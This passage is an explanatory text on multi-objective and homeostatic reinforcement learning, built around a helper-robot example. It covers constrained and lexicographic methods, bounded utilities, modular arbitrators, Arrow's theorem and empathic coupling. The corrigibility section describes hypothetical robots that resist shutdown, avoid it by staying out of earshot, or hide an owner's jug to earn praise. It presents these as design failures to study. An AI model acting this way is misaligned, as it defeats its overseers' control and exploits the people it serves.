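The multiplier λ is the price of falling short. The robot looks for the policy π that makes L as large as possible, and after each round of training the algorithm adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(c − J_battery(π)))

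The price rises when the battery score is too low and falls when it is higher than necessary, but never below zero. The learning rate η sets the size of the adjustments. Suppose the owner requires an average battery score of 3, η is 0.1, and the robot fully adapts to the new price in every round:

| Round | λ | L for helping | L for charging | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | Helps |
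| 2 | 0.3 | 9.1 | 2.1 | Helps |
| 3 | 0.6 | 8.2 | 4.2 | Helps |
| 4 | 0.9 | 7.3 | 6.3 | Helps |
| 5 | 1.2 | 6.4 | 8.4 | Charges |
| 6 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 3.5 | Helps |

Alternating scores 4 + λ, which is never the highest score. λ rises by 0.3 after a round of helping and falls by 0.7 after a round of charging, so in the long run the robot charges 30% of the time. It averages 3 in battery safety and 7 in praise, the most praise it can get within the limit. λ fluctuates around 1, where helping and charging score equally.

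In any one round, though, the robot follows one of the extremes. An engineer who stopped training after round 5 would get a robot that only charges. She would have to keep the mixture, for instance by saving each round's policy and having the robot pick one at random each morning. The robot also doesn't charge at all in the first four rounds, which would be a poor start for a real robot. Starting the multiplier at 2 would make it charge first.

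The multiplier is a weight on battery safety, but the algorithm finds it instead of the designer. If people gave praise out of 100, the multiplier would settle around 10 instead of 1, and the robot would still help on 70% of days. With the earlier 5% limit on the risk of a flat battery, the multiplier would settle around the break-even penalty of 75.

### Averages, single days and conflicting limits

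An average of 3 allows the robot to neglect its battery completely on 70% of days. If the owner instead requires a score of at least 3 every day, the robot cannot help all day. It alternates, which earns more praise than charging, and receives 4, so the daily guarantee reduces its praise by 3 points. The owner could also limit the probability of a bad day. If the robot must reach 3 on at least 90% of days, it can alternate on those days and help all day on the rest, for an average praise of 4.6.

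A designer who worries most about the worst moment can make limiting it the top objective. The algorithm in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) records the highest cost so far as part of the state and minimises the highest cost on the whole path. It then uses the next objective to choose among actions that are within a small slack of the best on the first. The drawback is that once the agent has incurred a very high cost, further costs that are just as high don't affect the top objective.

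Qiu and colleagues object that constraints are not ranked, so a problem may have no solution when they conflict. If the owner wanted averages of at least 6 in both praise and battery safety, no policy would satisfy her, because the two averages add up to at most 10 under any mixture of the three routines. The multipliers would keep rising. With a ranking, the robot would meet the more important requirement and come as close as it could to meeting the other.

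A ranking also helps when the designer doesn't know how safe the robot can be. For agents that adjust a policy directly, Skalse and colleagues enforce priority with the same Lagrangian, but set the required level to the best score the agent achieves on the higher-ranked reward, minus a small tolerance. They compared their methods with three constrained-learning algorithms, running each ten times in three simulated environments.

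In one task, the agent balanced a pole on a cart and was penalized for leaving a safe region. All the lexicographic methods learned fairly safe policies, as did two of the three constrained ones. In the second task, the agent crossed a large grid with unsafe squares, and one step in ten moved it in a random direction. The safest agent, a lexicographic one, earned no reward at all, perhaps because every route to the goal carried some risk. A helper robot with the same priorities might never leave its charger. Two other lexicographic methods were about as safe as the better constrained ones and earned more reward.

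In the third, the agent drove a car through a busy junction, with a reward of 10 for reaching its destination and a penalty of 1 for each collision. Every method had about as many collisions as an agent acting at random, but still learned to earn more reward. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully, since the agents made progress on the lower-ranked objective when the top one was too hard. A designer who put safety first might prefer a car that refused to enter the junction, which would require a separate rule for stopping when no action is safe enough. Skalse and colleagues also caution that their algorithms aim for a safe policy at the end of training and don't guarantee safety during it.

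### Making each extra point count less

The square root, which modelled caution earlier, is a concave utility, meaning that it rises ever more slowly. Suppose the owner takes the square root of each score and adds them. She could do this for each day or for the long-run averages:

| Plan | Average of the daily utilities | Utility of the averages |
|---|---|---|
| Always help | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Always stay at the charger | 3.16 | 3.16 |
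| Alternate between the two | 4 | 4 |
| Toss a coin each morning | 3.16 | 4.47 |

As before, alternating is best by the daily measure, and the coin toss is best by the other. The same choice arises within a day. In *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert ask whether an agent should transform each reward as it arrives or transform its estimates of future reward. In the comments on the post, a team member explains that transforming each reward is more cautious, because good moments can't cancel out bad ones before the transformation, but it also slows learning.

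*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that such curved utilities represent people's preferences more accurately than a weighted sum but complicate the algorithms. Curved utilities also don't solve the problem of units. If people gave praise out of 100, the square-root rule would score helping all day at √100 = 10 and alternating at √40 + √4, or about 8.3, so the robot would help all day.

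Adding the logarithms of the two scores would fix this problem. It ranks plans in the same order as multiplying the scores, and a tenfold change in the praise scale multiplies every product by 10 without changing their order. But the ranking would then depend on where each scale starts. If battery safety ran from 10 to 20 instead of 0 to 10, the products would be 100 for helping, 56 for alternating and 0 for charging, and helping would win again. Smith and colleagues list both the scale and the zero point of each objective among the open questions.

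### Bounded utilities and soft priorities

A square root has no upper limit, so enough praise can still make up for any loss of battery safety. A bounded utility has a ceiling. Al-Husaini and Rolf, in *Getting Priorities Right*, combine needs with a bounded function and add a priority constant for each need. For the helper robot, with V for the expected return on each need, it would be

U = −exp(−(V_battery − 5)) − exp(−V_praise)

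The constant of 5 gives the battery priority until its value reaches 5. If the praise value is 0 and the battery value is 2, a small increase in the battery value raises utility about 20 times as much as the same increase in praise. At a battery value of 5 the two increases have the same effect, and at 7 the increase in praise has about seven times the effect. The praise term can rise by at most 1, from −1 to 0, so no amount of praise can make up for a fall in the battery value from 5 to 4, which lowers utility by about 1.72. Praise could make up for a fall from 5 to 4.5, which lowers it by 0.65.

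Al-Husaini and Rolf used this method, called C-MORE, to rank curiosity below an agent's upkeep. The agent explored two grid worlds, one of 7 by 7 squares and one of 7 by 20. Moving used energy, some squares restored energy or physical health, and others did damage. The agent also earned a curiosity reward for visiting unfamiliar squares. C-MORE gave each bodily need a priority constant of 5 and curiosity a constant of 0. The comparison agent maximised a weighted sum. The table shows the percentage of time steps at which an agent's total for a need was significantly negative, over ten runs of 100,000 steps:

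| World | Need | Weighted sum | C-MORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Energy and health as one need | 43.77 | 1.07 |
| Small | Energy | 96.54 | 1.74 |
| Small | Health | 6.82 | 1.38 |
| Large | Energy and health as one need | 91.37 | 2.15 |
| Large | Energy | 96.75 | 9.89 |
| Large | Health | 57.52 | 2.17 |

The C-MORE agent explored about as well as the weighted-sum agent and looked after itself much better. However, the comparison may have put the weighted sum at an unnecessary disadvantage. The curiosity reward could reach about 7.9 per step, while a move reduced energy by only 0.1. Al-Husaini and Rolf do not report trying a smaller weight on curiosity, which might have prevented much of the neglect.

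Smith and colleagues tested a different curved function against a thresholded ranking. Their function turns a positive score x into ln(x + 1) and a negative one into 1 − exp(−x). A gain of 3 therefore counts as about 1.4, and a loss of 3 as about −19. In one task, an agent carried bottles along a corridor. It could carry two at once, but then it might drop and break one at any step. The thresholded agent avoided breakages up to a set level before it optimized for speed.

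Both agents did equally well by the end of training, but the loss-averse agent did better while learning. The thresholded agent sometimes stopped moving while holding two bottles, because any step towards finishing carried too much risk. Smith and colleagues call this decision paralysis and suggest that it could be a good moment for the agent to ask a person for help.

They had expected the thresholded agent to lose more performance than the loss-averse agent when they changed the scale of the safety reward, since its threshold suited only one scale. The evidence was mixed. Across four tasks with the safety reward multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 100, the loss-averse agent did better than the thresholded agent in 5 of 16 cases and worse in 2. It also did poorly on a task that involved pushing a box without trapping it in a corner. A well-chosen threshold is hard to beat, so the case for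 the loss-averse function is strongest when nobody knows where to set the threshold.

The loss-averse agent's utility function has no upper bound. In another experiment, agents had to keep up their food and drink but could also collect gold. When a visit to the gold square brought 16 times as much as a visit to the food square, the loss-averse agent spent about 258 of the last 5,000 steps on the gold square, which slightly reduced its food and drink. An agent with a bounded utility spent about 40 steps there. If gold stands for praise, a robot with a bounded utility stays near its charger however much praise it is offered, while one with an unbounded utility can respond to an unusually good opportunity.

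The two approaches can also be combined. A member of Smith's team suggests ranking a group of safety objectives above a group of performance objectives, with curved utilities inside each group. The robot could then accept a little wear on its motors for a fuller battery, but it could not sacrifice its motors or its battery for praise.

### Which signal should come first?

Someone has to decide the order of any ranking. Skalse and colleagues open with Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own existence last. In the earlier example, a harsh enough scolding made the robot accept shutdown, but no scolding could do so if the robot's ranking put staying on strictly above every human signal.

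If human signals instead rank above survival, a child who keeps asking the robot to play could run its battery flat, and a vandal could tell it to drive down the stairs. Ranking praise first also wouldn't make the robot easy to switch off, because shutdown ends the praise. A designer should therefore rank two kinds of human signal separately, praise, which the robot seeks as a reward, and instructions, which it should follow whether or not they lead to reward.

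An intermediate ranking could put authorised shutdown first, survival next and casual praise last. This is how it compares with some alternatives in three situations:

| Ranking, highest first | Owner switches the robot off | Visitor asks it to stay and chat at 5% charge | Owner urgently needs medicine at 5% charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival, human signals | Resists | Charges | Charges |
| Human signals, survival | Accepts | Chats until the battery dies | Fetches it |
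| Authorised shutdown, survival, casual praise | Accepts | Charges | Charges |
| Authorised shutdown, human safety, survival, casual praise | Accepts | Charges | Fetches it |

The medicine case is a good reason to add human safety as a priority above survival, as the rescue robots do. Survival should also mean keeping the battery and body within limits rather than staying switched on, because a robot with set points for these needs has less reason to avoid its owner once they are met.

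The top level is hard to design. If the robot earned a reward for each shutdown, it might press its own switch or misbehave until someone else did. A score of 0 for complying and −1 for resisting avoids this, but the robot could still avoid shutdown by staying out of earshot. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) draws on five requirements for a corrigible agent, one that accepts correction. Such an agent must shut down when asked, not prevent people from asking, not seek its own shutdown, build only successors that also obey, and otherwise pursue its goal.

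Nayebi scores an agent on five things, in descending order of importance: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The agent maximises a weighted sum of these scores, with large gaps between the weights. Suppose waiting for approval scores 1, acting without it scores −1, and the task score ranges from −10 to 10 and has a weight of 1. Considering only deference and the task, acting without approval can gain at most 20 on the task but loses twice the weight on deference, so any deference weight above 10 makes waiting the best choice. This works because the task reward is bounded; if the agent could earn unlimited reward from praise, no weight would be large enough.

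Nayebi also proves that no single reward can meet all five requirements in every environment where the agent can replace its later rewards with a larger constant and where some catastrophes earn positive reward. But Nayebi's agent also maximises one number, which combines five weighted scores. Its protection comes from what those scores measure and how far apart their weights are.

The guarantee for a single decision is exact, but the guarantee for a sequence of decisions covers very few agents. The second guarantee requires every safety margin to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and M is the largest combined reward possible in one step. One of the margins can't be larger than the weight on avoiding irreversible effects, and M is always more than four and a half times that weight. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 0.1, which means a reward one step away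 counts for less than a tenth of its value. Nayebi suggests widening the gaps between the weights as γ rises, but that would also increase M.

Nayebi proves that being corrigible and being beneficial are independent, so an obedient agent may still do harm. Nayebi guarantees a benefit only if the supervisor stops the agent whenever its action is expected to be worse than shutdown. The ranking has no separate level for survival, although a designer could count the power supply among the things the agent should avoid disrupting. If the helper robot had to wait for approval before every action, it could run out of power while its owner slept. She could prevent this by giving it standing permission to charge.

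The robot also has to know whose instructions count. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) defines a corrigible agent as one that doesn't resist attempts by authorised parties to change its goals. Holtman builds a safety layer that gives an agent this property and an incentive to protect the layer's main parts, but warns that forces in a hostile environment may be strong enough to break the layer. A home robot that wrongly resists a shutdown could injure somebody, whereas one that wrongly obeys usually just leaves its owner without help for an afternoon. It could therefore accept a shutdown from anyone but require proof of identity before restarting or changing its goals. A burglar could then switch it off but not put it to work. A robot that keeps a patient alive would need a stricter check, or a way to hand over its work before it stops.

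## A separate learner for each need

A designer who keeps praise and battery safety as separate rewards can also give each one its own learner. In modular reinforcement learning, each need has a module with its own reward and its own estimates of each action's value. A rule called the arbitrator combines these estimates to choose an action.

One advantage of separate modules is that each has less to learn. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) describes a rabbit on a five-by-five grid that has to find food and avoid a wolf. The rabbit, the food and the wolf can each be on any of 25 squares, so a single learner faces 25³ = 15,625 states. Separate food and wolf modules each track only the rabbit and one other object, so each faces 25² = 625 states. *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* uses modules for the same reason to model people in settings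 where many objects matter at once, and also lets each module have its own discount factor.

### Adding, urgency and votes

Suppose the helper robot's praise module values helping at 5 and charging at 1, while its battery module values helping at −3 and charging at 2. The simplest arbitrator adds the values for each action and picks the highest total:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s₁, a) + Q₂(s₂, a) + …

Here sᵢ is the part of the state that module i uses. Helping scores 5 − 3 = 2 and charging scores 1 + 2 = 3, so the robot charges.

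Another arbitrator uses an urgency rule, which gives control to the module that would lose the most value without it. The battery module would lose 5 if the robot helped instead of charging, and the praise module would lose 4 if it charged instead of helping, so the robot charges. With two modules and two actions, this rule always chooses the same action as adding the modules' values, but the two methods can choose different actions when a compromise is available. Suppose the robot could also tidy the hall around its charger, worth 4 to the praise module and 1 to the battery module. An arbitrator that adds would choose tidying, with a total of 5. The urgency rule would still send the robot to its charger, because tidying is not the highest-valued action for either module.

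An arbitrator could also give each module one vote, for the action it values most. The two modules would tie if they disagreed, so the designer needs more of them, but the vote can then produce a bad choice. If modules for praise, company and curiosity each assign a slightly higher value to going upstairs, they outvote the battery module by three to one, even at 2% charge. The result also depends on how the designer divides needs into modules, since separate modules for spoken praise and a thumbs-up button would give praise two votes.

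In *Q-error as a Selection Mechanism in Modular Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, Ring and Schaul have each module estimate both the value of each action and its own error in the current situation. They use the error estimates to help decide which module to rely on. This makes sense for their systems, where each module specializes in part of one task, but it suits competing needs less well. A battery module with little experience of a nearly empty battery may have its least reliable estimates when the robot most needs to charge.

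### Who controls the next step

Even with a sensible arbitrator, the robot will choose badly if the modules learn the wrong values. Suppose it is in the hall, where going upstairs earns 10 in praise, going down to the charger earns 8 in battery safety, and waiting earns nothing. Going upstairs or charging ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9, and each module learns by Q-learning, which calculates an action's value as if the best action will follow it. For the praise module, the best action after waiting is to go upstairs, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. For the battery module, it is to charge, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2.

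| Action | Praise module | Battery module | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go upstairs | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Go to the charger | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Wait in the hall | 9 | 7.2 | 16.2 |

The robot waits, and at the next step it faces the same table, so it waits again and never earns any reward. Each module's value for waiting would be correct if that module controlled the robot from then on, but the robot can't go upstairs and downstairs at once.

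*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) showed how to avoid this. Each module should learn with Sarsa (state, action, reward, state, action), an "on-policy" method, which values an action by what the robot actually does next. While the robot keeps waiting, the value of waiting falls towards zero in both modules, until going upstairs has the highest total value. If the robot then goes upstairs after any wait, the value of waiting is 9 in the praise module and 0 in the battery module. Going upstairs has a total value of 10, so the robot goes at once.

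Russell and Zimdars found that Sarsa modules with a summing arbitrator reach the best policy for the robot as a whole, while Q-learning modules lead to a worse one. This is because, for any given policy, the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. If every module evaluates the policy the robot is following, the modules' values add up to what a single learner would calculate for all the rewards added together.

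A module that receives only part of the state may not be able to learn accurate values. The battery module, for example, has to predict when the robot will charge, which depends partly on whether someone upstairs is offering praise. If the module's input doesn't include that person, the robot will seem to turn away from its charger at random. Russell and Zimdars report that their method allows much smaller state spaces in some cases, but not in all.

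### The single number returns

The same result shows that separate learners don't by themselves avoid reducing all the needs to a single number. With Sarsa modules and an arbitrator that sums their values, the robot ends up with the policy that one learner would find by maximising an equally weighted sum of the rewards. Like that learner, it can't be made to favour the alternating routine.

Using separate modules doesn't remove the choice of weights either, because the scale of each module's reward acts as a weight. Suppose the designer doubles the praise scale, so that the praise module values helping at 10 and charging at 2. Helping now scores 10 − 3 = 7 and charging scores 2 + 2 = 4, so the robot helps. The urgency rule also switches to helping, because the praise module's potential loss is now 8, while the battery module's is still 5.

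Simpkins and Isbell measured this effect with their rabbit. Its food module received 1 for eating and −0.1 for every other step. Its wolf module received −1 for meeting the wolf and 0.1 for every step without it. When they multiplied the wolf module's rewards by 10, a rabbit that chose actions by adding the modules' Sarsa values settled at a lower overall score. They point out that earlier modular systems avoided the problem because one team wrote all the modules and could give their rewards comparable scales.

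Modules with different discount factors can also make an agent switch to a worse plan and stay with it. The earlier robot, which can chat or do maintenance each day, has discount factors of 0.5 for praise and 0.9 for maintenance. If it currently does maintenance every day, its Sarsa modules' values add up to 3.0 for maintenance today and 3.2 for chatting today, so it starts to chat. Once it chats every day, the totals are 1.0 for chatting and 0.8 for a day of maintenance, so it never goes back, even though its original plan was worth 3.0.

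Keeping the values separate makes the weights easy to see and change. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* models people as having two parallel learners, one for money and one for a form of curiosity, and combines their values in a weighted sum. The model fitted people's behaviour best when the second learner sought novelty. This is evidence that people seek novelty, but it doesn't show that they use separate learners, because a single learner with both rewards might have explored in much the same way.

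New weights can change the robot's behaviour at once, as in the example of the owner who hurt her back. But Sarsa values describe the policy the robot was following when it learned them. If those values are accurate, the new behaviour will be at least as good as the old, judged by the new weights, though the robot may need more learning to find the best policy.

### Four needs and four networks

If a summing arbitrator leads to the same policy as a single learner, the case for modules depends on how quickly and reliably they learn. Dulberg and colleagues tested this on their grid, where each of four resources was most plentiful around a different corner. The agent's four internal levels started at 0.5 and had set points of 5. Each fell by 0.004 per step, or one unit every 250 steps. The agent could see its own levels and the nine squares around it. It had to learn in a single run of 30,000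 steps while its levels were falling.

One version of the agent had a single neural network that learned from the combined drive. The other had four smaller networks, one for each resource, and chose the action with the highest total value across them. Both versions had about 1.09 million adjustable numbers. They also used the same discount factor, 0.5, which Dulberg and colleagues chose because it worked best for the single network.

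Both versions explored by making some moves at random. The researchers lowered the chance of a random move from 100% to 1% over a period that they varied from one step to 10,000. The single network did better with a longer period, but the length made little difference to the four networks, which did as well as the best single networks or better even with a period of one step. This could matter a great deal for a physical robot, since a random move at the top of a staircase could make it fall. A period of 10,000 steps means more than 5,000 random moves over the whole run, compared with about 300 at a constant 1%.

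Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each module provides exploration for the others. When the food module has the most influence, the agent moves towards food, and the water module learns about the squares along the way. Similarly, a trip upstairs for praise would teach the helper robot's battery module how much charge the stairs use. This depends on different needs drawing the agent to different places, which the four corners ensured.

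In the second test, the researchers ran 50 agents of each kind and fixed one internal level at 20 halfway through the run, well above any level the networks had been exposed to. Before the change, the four networks reached stable levels sooner, while the single network overshot its set points. Afterwards, the four networks kept the other three levels steady, while the single network's control of them got worse and did not clearly recover.

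A follow-up study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), compared the two designs in a wider variety of simulated environments. The modular agents again explored without added randomness. They also coped better when their environment changed and still kept their levels stable as the number of needs grew. The study attributes both results to this exploration and to a more efficient representation of what each module has to know.

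### Were the two agents pursuing the same goal?

In the 2022 experiment, the two designs had different goals as well as different networks. Write d₁ to d₄ for the distances of the four levels from their set points. The single network used the drive from the earlier examples, √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴). Each module used the same formula with only its own level, which gives √(dᵢ⁴) = dᵢ². The four modules together therefore worked to reduce d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + d₄², a different quantity. The table shows the reward for raising one level by one unit:

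| Situation | Single network | That level's module |
|---|---|---|
| All four levels are 4.5 units short, as at the start | 3.35 | 8 |
| One level is 1 unit short and the others are at their set points | 1 | 1 |
| The same, but another level is fixed at 20 | 0.002 | 1 |

At the start, a module received more than twice as much reward as the single network for the same improvement. In the last row, a level fixed at 20 is 15 units from its set point, which adds 15⁴ = 50,625 under the square root. Restoring another level then barely changes the total, so the single network's reward falls to about 1/450 of what it was. This is an extreme case of one need suppressing interest in another, which Yoshida and colleagues list among the normal properties of a combined drive.

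The single network therefore received an unfamiliar input and lost almost all its reward at the same time. The modules also received the unfamiliar input, since each network could see all four levels, but the rewards for the three remaining needs were unaffected. This could explain much of the difference after the change. It less obviously explains the difference in exploration, although the stronger rewards at the start may have helped the modules there too.

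A fairer test would give the single network the sum of the squared distances as its drive. Both designs would then have the same goal, and any remaining difference would come from how they learned. Another test could use an agent with four networks that all learned from the combined drive. *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants* (2025) describes how groups of varied value estimates can help an agent adapt to new tasks without forgetting old ones. Some of the modular agent's advantage might therefore come from having several networks, whether or not each one serves a separate need.

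The experiment also avoided the main difficulties of adding values. All four needs had the same set point, starting level and rate of decline, so their scales matched. The modules learned by a form of Q-learning, but the low discount factor limited the harm this could do. For the robot in the hall, a discount factor of 0.5 would make waiting worth 5 + 4 = 9, less than the 10 for going upstairs. But praise and battery safety have no natural common scale, and a robot that has to plan a day's charging needs a much higher discount factor.

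### Arrow's theorem

A designer might hope to find an arbitrator that works whatever scales the modules use. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas argued in 2006 that no fully satisfactory one exists. Their argument treats the modules as voters and applies a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which concerns procedures for turning people's separate preferences into one collective ranking, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains. Simpkins and Isbell list five properties that an arbitrator should have:

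- Universality: it can handle any possible set of modules.
- Unanimity: if every module prefers one action, the robot takes it.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the choice between two actions doesn't depend on whether a third is available.
- Scale invariance: multiplying one module's values by a positive number doesn't change the choice.
- Non-dictatorship: no module gets its way every time.

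If the robot has at least three actions to choose from, no arbitrator can have all five properties. Scale invariance causes most of the difficulty. Without a common scale, the arbitrator can't determine whether a gap of 4 in the praise module matters more than a gap of 5 in the battery module. It can use little besides each module's ranking of the actions, as in a count of ranked ballots.

Rankings have their own problem, which is that the winner can depend on an action the robot doesn't take. Suppose each module gives 2 points to its top-ranked action, 1 to the next and none to the last. The praise module ranks helping above charging, and the battery module ranks charging above helping. If the third action is to dance on the stairs, which earns a little praise and uses more power than helping, helping wins by 3 points to 2. If the third action is to stand idle in the hall, which earns no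 praise and uses little power, charging wins by 3 points to 2. Each module ranks helping and charging in the same order in both cases.

Here is how several rules respond when the praise scale doubles in the original example, and which property each gives up:

| Arbitrator | Choice before | Choice after | Property it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the values | Charge | Help | Scale invariance |
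| Let the module with most to lose decide | Charge | Help | Scale invariance |
| Multiply the values | Charge | Charge | Unanimity |
| Award points by rank | Tie | Tie | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |
| Always follow the battery module | Charge | Charge | Non-dictatorship |

Multiplying the modules' values can favor the wrong action when both values are negative. An action worth −4 to each module would score 16 and beat charging, which scores 2, even though charging has the higher value in both modules. The last rule gives the battery strict priority and doesn't use praise even to break ties.

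The theorem matters less when one designer builds both modules, because she doesn't need an arbitrator that can handle every possible set of modules. She can decide how much praise a full battery is worth, put both modules on that scale and add their values. This is consistent with the theorem and requires the same judgement as choosing weights.

The difficulty becomes serious when modules come from different developers. Suppose the robot's owner downloads a module for playing with children, and its developer has scored a good game at 1,000. Added to the other modules' values, that score would keep the robot playing until its battery died. Fitting a learner's estimates to its reward creates no incentive to exaggerate them, but a company that wants people to use its module might have a reason to inflate its scores.

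### An arbitrator with a reward of its own

Bhat, Isbell and Mateas proposed giving up non-dictatorship and putting a "benevolent dictator" in charge of the modules, but left open how it should choose between them. Simpkins and Isbell supplied a method called Arbi-Q, in which the arbitrator is itself a reinforcement learner with its own reward for the agent's overall goal. At each step, the arbitrator chooses a module, the agent takes that module's preferred action, and the arbitrator learns from the result. It never compares the modules' values, so those values can be on different scales.

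For the rabbit, the arbitrator received a reward of 1 for finding food, 0.5 for a step that avoided the wolf without finding food, and 0 for meeting the wolf. It learned to follow the wolf module when the wolf was close and the food module when the wolf was far away. It scored about as well as the agent that added Sarsa values on matching scales, and multiplying the wolf module's rewards by 10 did not lower its scores. It also learned equally well when the modules used Q-learning, because it judged each module by what happened after following that module's advice.

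Arbi-Q had one advantage in the comparison, because its arbitrator learned from the score that Simpkins and Isbell used to judge both agents, while the other rabbit learned only from its modules' rewards. But the main result doesn't depend on this advantage, because changing the scale of one module harmed only the rabbit that added values.

Modules were meant to reduce the number of values an agent needs, but Arbi-Q loses some of that reduction. An arbitrator that considers the whole state of the rabbit's world needs 15,625 × 2 = 31,250 values, one for each combination of state and module. A single learner needs 15,625 × 4 = 62,500, because the rabbit can move in four directions. The arbitrator therefore needs half as many values as the single learner, before counting the modules' own values, and would need just as many if there were as many modules as actions.

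The designer also has to write the arbitrator's reward, which is again a single number. Simpkins and Isbell suggest asking why the agent has each goal. The rabbit eats and avoids the wolf in order to live longer, so a long life with plenty of food can serve as the overall goal. The helper robot's two needs are harder to combine. It charges partly so that it can go on helping, but its owner still has to decide how much help today is worth a shorter working life. Somebody has to put that decision into the arbitrator's reward before the arbitrator can learn when to follow each module.

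Arbi-Q also gives control to one module at a time, so the robot would never choose the compromise of tidying the hall around its charger, because neither module ranks it first. Dulberg and colleagues suggest another kind of learned arbitrator that would adjust each module's weight from moment to moment. It could choose the compromise, but it too would need a reward to learn which weights were good.

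## Making another agent's need part of one's own

Every module in the last section served the robot itself, including the one for praise. Coupling gives the robot a reason to help its owner even when she won't thank it, by adding her drive to its own:

D = D_self + w·D_partner

The weight w determines how much her distress counts. The reward is still the amount by which D falls, so the robot can now relieve its own distress by relieving hers.

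### When the owner is thirsty

Suppose each drive is the square of a deficit and w, the weight on the owner's drive, is 0.5. If the robot is 3 units short of energy and its owner is 4 units short of water, the coupled drive is 9 + 0.5 × 16 = 17.

| Robot's energy deficit | Owner's water deficit | One unit of charge earns | One unit of water earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
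| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2.5 |

The robot charges a little, fetches some water, charges again and goes back for more water.

A robot rewarded with praise for each glass would behave differently. It would stop when the owner is too ill to speak, and keep bringing water after she has had enough if she goes on thanking it. It could also hide her jug so that she needs its help again. The coupled robot gains nothing by hiding the jug. If it raises the drive by 4 and brings it back down one step later, it earns −4 + 0.9 × 4 = −0.4 at a discount factor of 0.9. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's learner, which cleared boulders for another player, was closer to the praised robot because it helped to earn a caregiver's predicted approval.

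Coupling also differs from observation. A designer could add the owner's thirst to the robot's state and leave w at 0. The robot could then predict when she will get up for a drink, but her thirst would not change its reward.

*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) describes an earlier method that combines values instead of drives. The agent imagines swapping places with another agent and uses its own past experience to estimate how good that position is. It then averages this estimate with the value of its own position, weighted by a "selfishness" parameter. The method assumes that the other agent's rewards resemble the learner's, which is reasonable for physical damage but not for many other things. For example, a helper robot using this method might lead its tired owner to a charger because charging is good for the robot.

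### Sharing food with a partner

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested coupling in three simulated tasks. The first imitates experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food and chooses at each step whether to eat it or pass it to the other agent, the Partner, which can only wait. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of becoming low at each step, and low energy stays low until the agent eats. The episode ends if either agent has low energy for ten steps in a row.

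The drive is about 0.05 at high energy and 3.00 at low energy. With w = 0.5, a hungry Partner therefore adds about 1.5 to the Possessor's drive. Yoshida and Man compared four conditions, with 20 runs of each:

| Condition | Possessor sees the Partner's energy | Partner's drive counts |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes |

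Only the two coupled conditions led to long episodes in which both agents survived. Without coupling, the Possessor rarely passed food, even when it could see that the Partner was hungry. A coupled Possessor that could see the Partner's energy passed food mainly when the Partner needed it, while one that couldn't see it passed food very often as a precaution.

In the second task, the Partner is at the left end of a row of five squares and the food is at the right end, so a delivery and the walk back take the Possessor ten steps. Each agent's energy is now a continuous level with a set point of 0. It falls by 0.003 per step and rises by 0.1 with each portion, and the episode ends if either agent's level leaves the range from −1 to 1. Each agent needs a portion about every 33 steps, so the Possessor has enough time to feed both.

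In the third task, both agents move around an open field and can collect, eat and share food. An agent can't move if its energy falls below −0.7, which sometimes happens through random accidents. The other agent then has about 300 steps to bring it food before it dies. In one run, a coupled agent fetched a food pellet for its stranded partner, which could then move again. As in the first two tasks, agents learned to help only when their drives were coupled.

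The Possessor has no selfish reason to keep the Partner alive, even though the episode ends when the Partner dies. It would have one if it earned a reward for every step it survived, but it earns a reward only when its drive falls. If it eats at every step in the first task, its energy stays high and its reward stays at 0, so it loses nothing when the episode ends. The results fit this, since the uncoupled Possessor let the Partner starve.

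### Reading hunger from an expression

In these experiments, the simulation gave the Possessor the Partner's exact energy level or drive, but a robot would have to work out how someone is doing from their face or voice. Yoshida and Man therefore gave each agent an "expression", a list of five numbers that a fixed neural network, the same one for both agents, computes from its energy. The Possessor has access to its own energy and expression, so it can train a second network, the decoder, to estimate energy from expression. It then applies the decoder to the Partner's expression.

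These are the average numbers of steps that both agents survived in the row of five squares. Where the table shows a range, Yoshida and Man tested two versions, one in which the Possessor saw the raw expression and one in which it saw the decoded energy level:

| Decoder | Observation only | Coupling only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 342–356 | 2,147 | 2,625–2,812 |
| Untrained | 295–368 | 1,628 | 1,125–1,182 |

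A Partner that starts at its set point and never eats lasts about 333 steps, so observation alone seems not to have helped. The 95% confidence intervals for 2,147 (±558) and 2,812 (±368) overlap, so the advantage of adding observation to coupling is less certain.

Surprisingly, coupling helped even with an untrained decoder, whose readings of the Partner were meaningless. Yoshida and Man suspect this is related to energy being continuous, since it did not happen in the first task. One possible explanation is that a random decoder's output still changes when the Partner eats, and in some runs may happen to change in the direction that rewards feeding. The wide interval (1,628 ± 795) suggests that some runs went well and others failed.

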